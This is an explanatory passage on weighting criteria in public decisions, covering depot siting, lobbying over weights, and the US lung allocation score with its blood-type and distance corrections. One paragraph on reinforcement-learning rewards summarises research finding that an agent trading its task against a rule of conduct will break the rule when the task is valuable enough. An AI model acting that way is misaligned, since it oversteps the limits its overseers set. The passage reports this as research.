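Even when the weights are fixed, the trade-off between criteria also depends on how their scores are scaled. In *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, Wolfert (2026) argues that the only valid way to combine preferences across criteria is to convert each criterion's scores to z-scores, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and then take a weighted sum. In his example, four options have points for functionality, footprint and cost, with weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The third and fourth options tie at 40 on the original points, but after the conversion the third is slightly ahead, with −0.394 against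 −0.439.

If we apply his rule to the depot with equal weights, a point of quietness counts for about 1.01 points of saving, and B wins. Without A, the standard deviations fall to 28.7 for saving and 22 for quietness. A point of quietness then counts for 1.30 points of saving, and D wins, as it did when the analyst rescaled the points to run from 0 to 100. So the result is unique only for a given list of sites. A council that had published "equal weights" would have kept its word in both cases, even though the rate of exchange between quietness and saving changed, which is a good reason to publish a rate in pounds and hold the analyst to it.

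### The dispute over a single reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, have debated a similar question. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, and held that a single number could represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a linear combination misses options in a dent of the frontier, as it misses site C, and that a single number can't represent some preferences, such as a strict order of priorities. They also objected that the engineers of a self-driving car are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers, and may not be responsible for how people use it. They wanted the program to learn the best behaviour for every possible trade-off,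 so that an overseer could choose one and change it after reviewing the results. The standard way of training language models on human feedback still maximises a single reward, according to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and work from 2024 and 2025 that keeps several rewards separate remains research. According to a survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a single reward favours whichever objective is easiest to improve. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a method that learns a separate reward from each stream of human feedback and trains a set of policies with different trade-offs. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give a mathematical argument against fixed weights. In their model, an agent that weighs its task against a rule of conduct will almost always break the rule once the task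 is valuable enough, even in situations where people never reward this. An agent that learns the trade-off from experience avoids the problem, but a badly designed environment can teach it the wrong trade-off, so whoever designs the environment makes the value judgement instead.

### Treating like cases alike

Judging each case afresh can lead to both more spending and more noise than necessary. Suppose a county needs two depots, one in the north and one in the south, and each district has six sites with the same points as the town's. The northern committee cares about noise and picks D, while the southern committee cares about money and picks A.

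| Choice | Total saving | Total quietness |
|---|---|---|
| D in the north, A in the south | 130 | 90 |
| B in both | 160 | 100 |

Both committees picked a site on the frontier, but a different pair of sites would have saved the county £300,000 a year more and been quieter overall. The northern committee acted as if a point of quietness were worth more than £12,500, and the southern one as if it were worth less than £4,000. This cannot happen if both committees maximise the same score with the same weights, because their choices then give the highest possible sum of the two scores, and any pair of sites that did better on both totals would have a higher sum.

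This is probably the best argument for fixing a weight, but it depends on adding up quietness across districts. Under the better plan, northern residents lose 40 points of quietness so that southern residents can gain 50. The northern residents might reasonably object, particularly if the savings go to the whole county. The committees may also have had a good reason to differ, such as a hospital next to the northern sites. In that case, the analyst should include the patients in the noise measurement and keep the same rate per person, so that anyone can check whether the reason justifies the difference.

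The committees also have to use the same fixed scales. Otherwise the same weight could mean a different rate in each district, and the committees would treat like cases differently while following the same rule.

A weight doesn't have to be secret to make the two decisions consistent, and if it were hidden, only insiders could confirm that it had worked. Consistency also doesn't always require a weight. *Multi criteria decision analysis to support HTA agencies* (Baltussen et al., 2019) describes it as repeatedly considering the same values. This standard is weaker, because both committees considered money and noise and still ended up with the worse pair of sites.

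### Lobbying over weights and criteria

Lobbyists can use a published sweep to see how much they need to change a weight. A group that wants D built knows it has to raise the value of a point of quietness by only a quarter, from £10,000 to £12,500. It can then commission a study designed to produce a higher figure, such as £13,000. If the weight were hidden, the group would not know how large an increase it needed, though it might find out if it had friends inside the council.

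People who set the weights themselves can also misstate them. Suppose the council averages its three members' declared weights. Their true weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 average 0.5, which selects B. The second councillor prefers D, so she declares 0.2. The average falls to 0.43 and D wins. The third councillor, who prefers B to D, can then declare a weight of 1, which brings the average back to 0.5 but leaves two of the three published weights false.

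Taking the middle weight would remove this temptation. The middle weight is 0.4, so D wins, and it stays at 0.4 however much the third councillor exaggerates. The other two already have the site they want, so they have no reason to exaggerate. But the council then ignores how strongly the third councillor feels, which is a value judgement made to get honest answers.

Alternatively, the council can fix the weight before anyone knows which sites are available, so that the neighbours of site B can't lobby for a weight that protects their own street. This works best against people who care about one particular site. Other groups, such as haulage firms, can still lobby because they know they will want a high weight on saving wherever the depot goes.

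Lobbyists who can't change the weights may try to change the criteria. Purshouse and McAlister describe this in a fable based on their own work. An island tribe is running out of copper for its tools and must decide whether to build an iron forge. If it does, the forge could make only scythe heads for the gatherers, or spearheads for the hunters as well. The tribe's analysts propose to judge each forge by its cost and by how well it would feed the tribe. The hunters insist on a separate criterion for killing animals. The gatherers, who had been content, then demand one for harvesting crops. The analysts know that this counts the same benefit more than once, but they give in because they dread telling the elders that the group could not agree.

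In the fable, each forge is scored out of 5. On feeding the tribe, a forge that makes both tools scores 4 and one that makes only scythe heads scores 3, if the hunters switch to fishing, so the spearheads are worth one extra point. When the hunters get killing animals added as a criterion, the two forges score 4 and 1 on it. With equal weights, the gap between their average scores doubles to two points, although nobody would eat any better. After the gatherers get their own criterion, on which both forges score 4, the gap is 1.33. Fixed weights would not have prevented this, but a written reason for each criterion might have, because the hunters would have had to explain what killing animals was for, apart from feeding people.

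### What a published weight leaves hidden

Publishing a weight can make an appraisal look more open than it is. A council that announces $w = 0.5$ and provides a slider invites residents to argue about $w$, but no position of the slider will produce C or F, because the analyst ruled out C by using a weighted sum and F by leaving out the square. Residents who try every weight and see only A, B, D or E may reasonably conclude that they have explored all the choices. The published weight also may not describe how much a criterion affects the result, as compilers of league tables have found.

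Sorrentino reports a related complaint, that a numerical answer makes decision makers complacent because they feel they have solved the problem. He accepts that this can happen but argues that people can learn to keep numbers in perspective. His reply is less convincing about residents, who see an appraisal once, than about officials, who read appraisals every week.

The same worry has divided specialists in health technology assessment, in which agencies advise whether a health system should pay for a treatment. Baltussen and colleagues reviewed ways of comparing treatments on several criteria, with and without scores, and judged each by whether it would improve the quality, consistency and transparency of the agencies' advice. DiStefano and Krubiner (2020), in *Beyond the numbers*, welcomed the review but strongly cautioned against scoring and weighting. They argue that these methods work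 against both quality and transparency, because the numbers can mask trade-offs within and between criteria and people without technical training can't follow them.

The depot's scores can hide trade-offs in both ways. A table that gives only the totals, 65 for B and 60 for D, doesn't show that choosing B means giving up 40 points of quietness for 50 points of saving. Within the quietness criterion, B's 50 points could mean moderate noise for everyone, or near silence on most streets and unbearable nights on one. Varying the weights shows the first trade-off but not the second, because the analyst averaged the streets before applying any weight.

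DiStefano and Krubiner would rely mainly on deliberation, with aids that show what health gains the same money could produce elsewhere. This resembles the performance matrix without scores, and *Multi-criteria analysis* has a chapter on decisions without weights. But *Health Benefit Package Revision Is an Art as Much as a Science* warns that stronger voices can dominate unstructured discussion, and that members decide less well as they tire from assessing many services. Purshouse and McAlister found that decision makers who avoid formal methods sometimes ignore whatever they can't express in money, which gives it a weight of zero.

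Setting the weights in public is also harder than its supporters suggest. Angelis and Montibeller, who study how health systems allocate resources, say that analysts usually can't get people to state their trade-offs between social values. Adding criteria so that nothing stays hidden can backfire too. *How can MCDA tools improve priority setting?* argues that a model with too many criteria becomes another black box, and that people in a meeting can't balance 10 or 15 considerations for a long list of treatments either. It proposes four broad criteria, covering the level and distribution of health outcomes and of other outcomes, and argues that people who favour deliberation should not abandon numbers.

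There is little evidence about which approach leads to better decisions, so the dispute rests mostly on arguments. But some of the masking is easy to prevent. The town could publish each street's noise readings next to the scores, state the weight in pounds, and list every site the analyst removed, with the reason. A resident reading that list would see that F was removed because it was worse than B on cost and noise, and could tell the council about the market square.

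## What happened when public bodies worked this way?

Since 9 March 2023, a weighted sum has ranked everyone in the United States who is waiting for a lung from a deceased donor. The weights are public, and researchers helped a committee choose them by mapping the trade-offs between deaths, travel and fairness. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees American transplants, has since changed the score twice. The first change corrected the effects of a faulty simulation, and the second was meant to stop OPTN members from bypassing the ranking.

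### From boundaries to points

OPTN used to sort candidates into groups and offer each organ to one group at a time. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues give the example of a child's organ that goes first to children within a fixed distance of the donor hospital, then to very sick adults within the same distance, then to children farther away. Such a boundary can keep an organ from the person who needs it most only because her hospital is outside it. Federal rules tell OPTN to make the best use of organs, place them efficiently and share them over as wide an area as feasible, but they don't specify how much of one aim it should give up for another.

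Under the new scoring system, each candidate gets a rating from 0 to 1 on every criterion. The score is the weighted sum of these ratings, out of 100 points.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Urgency (short expected survival without a transplant) | 25% |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25% |
| Being under 18 | 20% |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, height or immune sensitivity | 15% |
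| Placement efficiency (a short distance between the two hospitals) | 10% |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5% |

Several of the scales that produce the ratings are steep curves. According to the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), a candidate aged 12 or over who should survive $d$ days of the next year without a transplant originally got

$$25 \times \frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}$$

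points for urgency. The 25 in front is the weight, and the 25 inside the fraction sets how steep the curve is. Someone who should survive the whole year gets nothing, someone who should survive half of it gets 4.2 points, and someone with five days left gets about 24. Most of the points therefore go to people who are close to death.

### Arguing about outcomes instead of weights

A surgeon on the committee may have firm views about how many prevented deaths would justify flying lungs farther, but not know whether those views imply a weight of 5% or 15% on placement efficiency. The effect of a weight depends on who is waiting, where donors die and which offers hospitals turn down. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) maintains simulators that estimate this effect by replaying past donors and candidates under a proposed rule. Committees used to propose a rule, wait for the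 simulation, and try again. The kidney rules that preceded this programme took a decade to develop, during which well over 30 options went through the simulator.

Papalexopoulos and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did most of the simulating in advance:

1. They drew 10,000 sets of six weights at random, spread evenly over all the sets that add up to 100%.
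2. They ran each set through SRTR's 2015 simulator 20 times and averaged the results. Each run allocated 3,326 lungs among 6,546 candidates from 2009 to 2011.
3. They recorded 47 outcomes, such as deaths on the waiting list, the distance lungs travelled, and gaps in transplant rates between groups of patients.
4. They fitted a simple formula to each outcome, so that a computer could predict it from the weights without running the simulator again.
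5. They asked a solver for the weights that gave the best value of one outcome while keeping others within chosen limits (the ε-constraint method), and checked its answer in the simulator.

The random weights were examples for learning how weights relate to outcomes. Unlike in SMAA, they were not meant to represent anyone's opinion, so it didn't matter that nobody would have voted for most of them.

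Each formula in step 4 was the largest or the smallest of several linear functions of the weights. For an outcome that the researchers fitted with the largest, the prediction for weights $\lambda$ is

$$f(\lambda) = \max_k \,(a_k \cdot \lambda + b_k),$$

where the fitting procedure chooses the coefficients $a_k$ and $b_k$. Such a function can bend, but a solver can still handle it through linear constraints, and it found the best weights in seconds. Papalexopoulos and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated results that they had held back. The formulas explained between 85% and 99% of the variation in each outcome, and 96% on average.

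Committee members could now ask how few people would die if the typical lung travelled no more than 200 nautical miles and short candidates were no worse off, and get back the weights that came closest to achieving that result. If a proposed policy had an unwelcome side effect, they could add a limit on that outcome and solve again. Papalexopoulos and colleagues argue that this lets people contribute where their views are most useful, because few of them have any intuition about the weights themselves. The final score still needed a weight for every criterion, but the committee could choose the weights based on the outcomes they would produce.

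### Why placement efficiency got 10%

To help the committee decide how much distance should count, Papalexopoulos and colleagues repeatedly minimised deaths on the waiting list, raising the limit on median distance each time. They fixed the weight for children at 20%, gave equal weights to urgency and survival after a transplant, and didn't let gaps in transplant rates between blood types or height groups grow.

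As the weight on placement efficiency fell, lungs travelled farther from the donor to reach sicker people, and fewer people died waiting. Deaths declined quickly at first and then more slowly. The curve bent at a weight of about 10%, where the median lung travelled about 175 nautical miles (roughly 320 kilometres). The researchers found a similar bend when they measured transport by cost or by the share of lungs that had to fly. SRTR then simulated weights of 10%, 15% and 20% on patients from 2018 and 2019, and also found diminishing returns.

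This is good evidence that the bend didn't depend on one way of measuring transport. But, as with the bend at site B, people could still prefer a point beyond it, because longer journeys continued to save some lives.

For children, the researchers took a more cautious approach. At each weight, they had the solver search for the lowest transplant rate that children could have, whatever the other weights were. A weight of about 10% was enough to guarantee children the access they already had, and the guaranteed rate levelled off at weights of 15% to 20%. An earlier informal analysis had suggested 30%, but the committee chose 20%, which left more points for other criteria.

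OPTN's Board approved the score in December 2021. Papalexopoulos and colleagues projected that it would reduce deaths on the waiting list by about 20%, or roughly 60 a year. SRTR's own simulations gave a reduction of about 40%, or 87 a year, for a different group of patients.

### Fewer lungs for blood type O

In the first three months, lung transplants rose 15.9% overall, and the number of candidates who died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 52 to 30, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. But transplants for candidates with blood type O fell from 308 to 276, while they rose for every other blood type. Type O candidates made up about half the waiting list, and their share of transplants dropped from 45.8% to 35.4%.

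People with type O blood can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, but people of any blood type can accept type O lungs. To address this, the old rules generally offered lungs first to candidates with the same blood type as the donor. The new score instead gave type O candidates extra points. Blood type had a weight of 5%, but the scale was so steep that type O candidates got only 0.455 of the 5 points, while type A candidates got 0.0455.

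The urgency formula shows how small that advantage was. A type O candidate expected to survive the whole year would rank below an otherwise identical type A candidate expected to survive 325 days. As a result, the share of lungs from type O donors that went to type O recipients fell from 86.3% before the change to 67.5% afterwards (Swanner, 2023, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*).

The committee had foreseen that type O candidates might need more help and considered giving blood type a larger weight. It decided against this because SRTR's simulations in 2021 showed the transplant rate for type O candidates rising under every version of the score it was considering, so extra points seemed likely to give them an unfair advantage. When their transplant rate fell instead, SRTR's staff re-examined the simulator and found that it had allowed candidates to receive lungs from donors of any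 blood type. Many of the extra type O transplants in the simulation involved incompatible lungs, which no surgeon would transplant. The live matching system did screen for blood type, so the error affected the design of the score but did not lead to patients being sent incompatible lungs.

### Why no weight sweep could have found the error

A weight sweep varies the weights but not the data, which was Hyde's main complaint about such methods. Here the simulator broke the same medical rule under every set of weights, so a sweep could not expose the fault.

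More computation wouldn't have helped either. Averaging 20 runs reduces chance variation, but not an error that occurs in every run. A formula that explains 98% of the variation in simulated results will also reproduce the simulator's mistakes. Papalexopoulos and colleagues warn that any bias in a simulator passes into the formulas fitted to it.

They had also required that the gap between blood types not grow. That limit protects patients only if the simulator models blood types correctly. SRTR found the error in its 2021 simulator, and the MIT team later adjusted the 2015 version it had used. Swanner does not make clear whether the older version had the same error from the start.

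The committee caught the problem because its monitoring plan included the number of transplants for each blood type, so it compared the predicted numbers with those for real patients. In principle, someone could have checked earlier, also without using the weights, by listing the simulated transplants by donor and recipient blood type and looking for impossible pairs.

### Correcting the scale

The committee examined weights for blood type from 0% to 20%. It found that it could generally help type O candidates more, without raising overall deaths, by keeping the weight at 5% and changing the rating scale. It started from the share of donors that each blood type cannot accept, stretched those shares so that type O got the full rating of 1, and used a shallower curve.

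| Blood type | Donors the candidate can't accept | Points from March 2023 | Points from 27 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 38% | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 14% | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A type A candidate now has to be much sicker to overtake the type O candidate who is expected to survive the year, with an expected survival of about 170 days instead of 325. Anyone who compared only the published weights would have missed this, because blood type counted for 5% both before and after.

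The committee turned down a straight-line scale, which would have given type B and type A candidates more points, because its estimated median distance was 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the curve the committee chose. It also rejected two scales that tied type O's points to how sick recipients currently were, because the committee would have had to keep updating them. Public comment lasted two weeks, and the new points took effect less than three months after the committee saw the monitoring report.

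Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, measured the effect of the correction by comparing adult candidates from the six and a half months before it with those from an equal period after. They adjusted for urgency, height, hospital, immune sensitivity and expected survival after a transplant. The transplant rate for type O candidates rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%), from 40% to 52% of the rate for comparable type A candidates before the correction.

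They also estimated what would have happened if the new points had applied from the start, keeping the total number of transplants fixed. Type O candidates would have received about 58 more transplants, type A candidates about 48 fewer and type B candidates about 10 fewer. There would have been 4.6 fewer deaths among type O candidates and 4.8 more among types A and B, so the total would have stayed at about 105, with no lives saved overall. The case for the correction is that one group should not bear so much more of the shortage because of its blood type, and how much that is worth cannot be determined by simulation.

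Lyden and colleagues call this second analysis exploratory, and any comparison of two periods can reflect other changes, such as a different mix of donors. They reran the main analysis on the first four months of each period, before a late rise in type O donors, and got essentially the same result. They could not adjust for the exceptions that doctors can request, which type O candidates used disproportionately, so the remaining gap may be larger than it appears.

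The correction also reduced the difference in transplant rates between tall and short candidates, although nobody had changed the points for height. In a weighted sum, changing the points for blood type also changes how often every other criterion determines the order.

The original score had mixed results for type O candidates. According to OPTN's unadjusted one-year figures, which Lyden and colleagues report, the death rate among those waiting fell by about 32% after the score was introduced, although their transplant rate fell by about 15%. The death rate may have fallen because the score puts so much weight on urgency that the lungs they did receive went to the sickest of them. A February 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, describes higher transplant rates and fewer waiting-list deaths across all candidates, but a continuing disadvantage for type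 O.

### How far the lungs travelled

The projected distances were wrong too, or at least did not carry over to the patients of 2023.

| Policy and patients | Median distance in nautical miles |
|---|---|
| Simulated policy with 10% on placement efficiency, patients from 2009 to 2011 | about 175 |
| Observed in the three months before the score | 193 |
| Observed in the first three months of the score | 344 |
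| Observed from late June to September 2023 | 379 |
| Observed in the three months after the blood-type correction | 417 |

The last two observed figures come from OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*. The simulated figure comes from testing an optimised policy, close to the adopted one but not necessarily identical, on patients who were waiting more than a decade earlier. The difference between 175 and 344 therefore does not measure the simulator's error alone. SRTR's simulations on more recent patients did predict that distances would increase.

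Even so, the committee had seen a curve showing journeys of about 175 miles at a weight of 10%. Once the score was in use, the median journey was almost twice as long, so members who had accepted the trade-off at the bend of the curve got a different one. Hospitals may have accepted more distant lungs than the simulator assumed. Papalexopoulos and colleagues warn that the simulator's model of acceptance ignores how behaviour changes after a change of policy.

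A simpler method did better with the blood-type correction. SRTR took the real ranked lists from March to July 2023, reordered them by the new points, and assumed that the candidate in the same position on each list would get the lung. It estimated that the median distance would rise from 359 to 409 nautical miles. The observed median rose from 379 to 417. SRTR had data on recent patients and only a small change to predict, whereas the MIT team had to predict the effect of replacing the whole system.

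### The emergency change of 2026

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency responsible for OPTN, reported that since the score took effect, more lungs had been allocated out of sequence, meaning that people at the top of the list were passed over. The lung committee had been planning further help for type O candidates, but OPTN's Board told it to deal first with how hard lungs had become to place, because lists now mixed candidates from many distant hospitals.

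On 20 November 2025 the Board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency change that raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight by one-eighteenth. Urgency, for example, went from 25% to 23.61%. The change also replaced the distance scale. OPTN's formulas give the following points.

| Distance between hospitals in nautical miles | Old points, out of 10 | New points, out of 15 |
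|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 8.3 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

Under the old scale, a candidate 1,000 miles away scored less than 2 points below one who was 100 miles away, and now the gap is more than 9 points. Suppose the distant candidate is expected to survive for half of the next year and the nearer one for all of it, and they are otherwise alike. The sicker candidate used to lead by 2.5 points, and now she trails by 5.5. If the Board had raised the weight to 15% but kept the old scale, she would still lead by 1.4 points. As with blood type, the new scale had a larger effect than a reader would expect from the published weights. It mostly affects long journeys, however, and at 500 miles the sicker candidate would still come first.

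The Board acted on much less modelling than the committee had used in 2021. According to the minutes for 13 November (OPTN, 2025), the committee thought that allocation out of sequence had many causes and affected several organs, and it recommended continuing to simulate alternatives. The Board's own minutes (OPTN, 2025) show that simulated deaths rose when placement efficiency had a weight above 15%, and that short candidates were particularly sensitive to the changes. They also note that allocation out of sequence was already falling towards its level before the score was introduced. The whole committee was uncomfortable with changing the score at that point, but it voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that this version would be the most responsible one if the Board decided it had to act immediately.

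The 10% weight had reflected a view about how far lungs should travel to save a life. The Board raised it mainly to get people to follow the ranking. A weight can serve that purpose, but the simulations gave little guidance on how well it would work, because they could estimate distances and deaths more easily than future compliance. OPTN says the change will not completely stop allocation out of sequence. If compliance was improving anyway, some of the benefit the Board hoped for would have come without the change, while any harm to distant patients would remain.

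The new score took effect on 7 May 2026, and OPTN invited public comments only after the Board had voted. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, objected that the Board had overridden the committee's "unanimous opposition". This slightly overstates what the minutes record, since the vote was conditional, but the committee had indeed not wanted the change. In comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the directors of lung programmes in California and Washington argue that the change reverses the aims of 2023 and will reduce access for their patients.

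One commenter, who works at an OPTN member institution, first opposed the change but partly revised his view. He now thinks a larger weight on distance could discourage hospitals from keeping candidates on the list until they are extremely ill. He also points out, correctly, that cutting the other weights in proportion leaves their ratios to one another unchanged, although they all now count for less against distance. Because the score is public, both sides could argue about the same five points.

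The comment period closed on 3 July 2026. The change expires after 12 months unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it.

OPTN had intended to move kidneys and other organs to the same kind of score. It listed the kidney project as paused in July 2025, and at the November meeting Board members were still discussing what the lung decision meant for "unpausing" work on other organs.

### School start times in Boston and San Francisco

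School districts face a similar problem when they set start times. One bus can serve several schools if they open at different times, so a staggered timetable saves money. But parents arrange jobs and childcare around the school day, and a district has no complete record of those arrangements to give an optimiser.

Boston's school district used an optimiser to produce a new timetable in 2017. Families learned how it would affect them when the district announced it, and many protested. The district withdrew the plan.

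In San Francisco, officials used an optimiser to explore many possible school schedules. If they disliked something in one schedule, they could ask for another, as the wastewater expert did with his treatment plant. The district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021, and the researchers who worked with it estimated that this saved more than $5 million a year in transport costs. About 27,000 parents and staff answered a survey after the change, and the researchers took the survey as evidence that the approach had worked.

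The comparison with Boston can't prove that San Francisco succeeded because its officials could explore different schedules. It involves only two cities, which differed in their schools, their politics and the timetables they proposed. San Francisco's families may have objected less because the new times suited them better, and they might have accepted the same timetable from a computer that offered no alternatives. San Francisco could also learn from what had gone wrong in Boston. The survey can't separate these explanations, because nobody in it experienced the same timetable after a different process. The case also provides little evidence about what happens when parents explore the schedules, because only officials did so.

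Boston's protest at least shows that preferences nobody gave the optimiser can be strong enough to stop a plan. San Francisco had trouble collecting such preferences when it set out to draw new school zones, the areas that determine which schools a family can choose from. People struggled to say what they wanted from a zone until they saw maps, perhaps because they were still forming their preferences.
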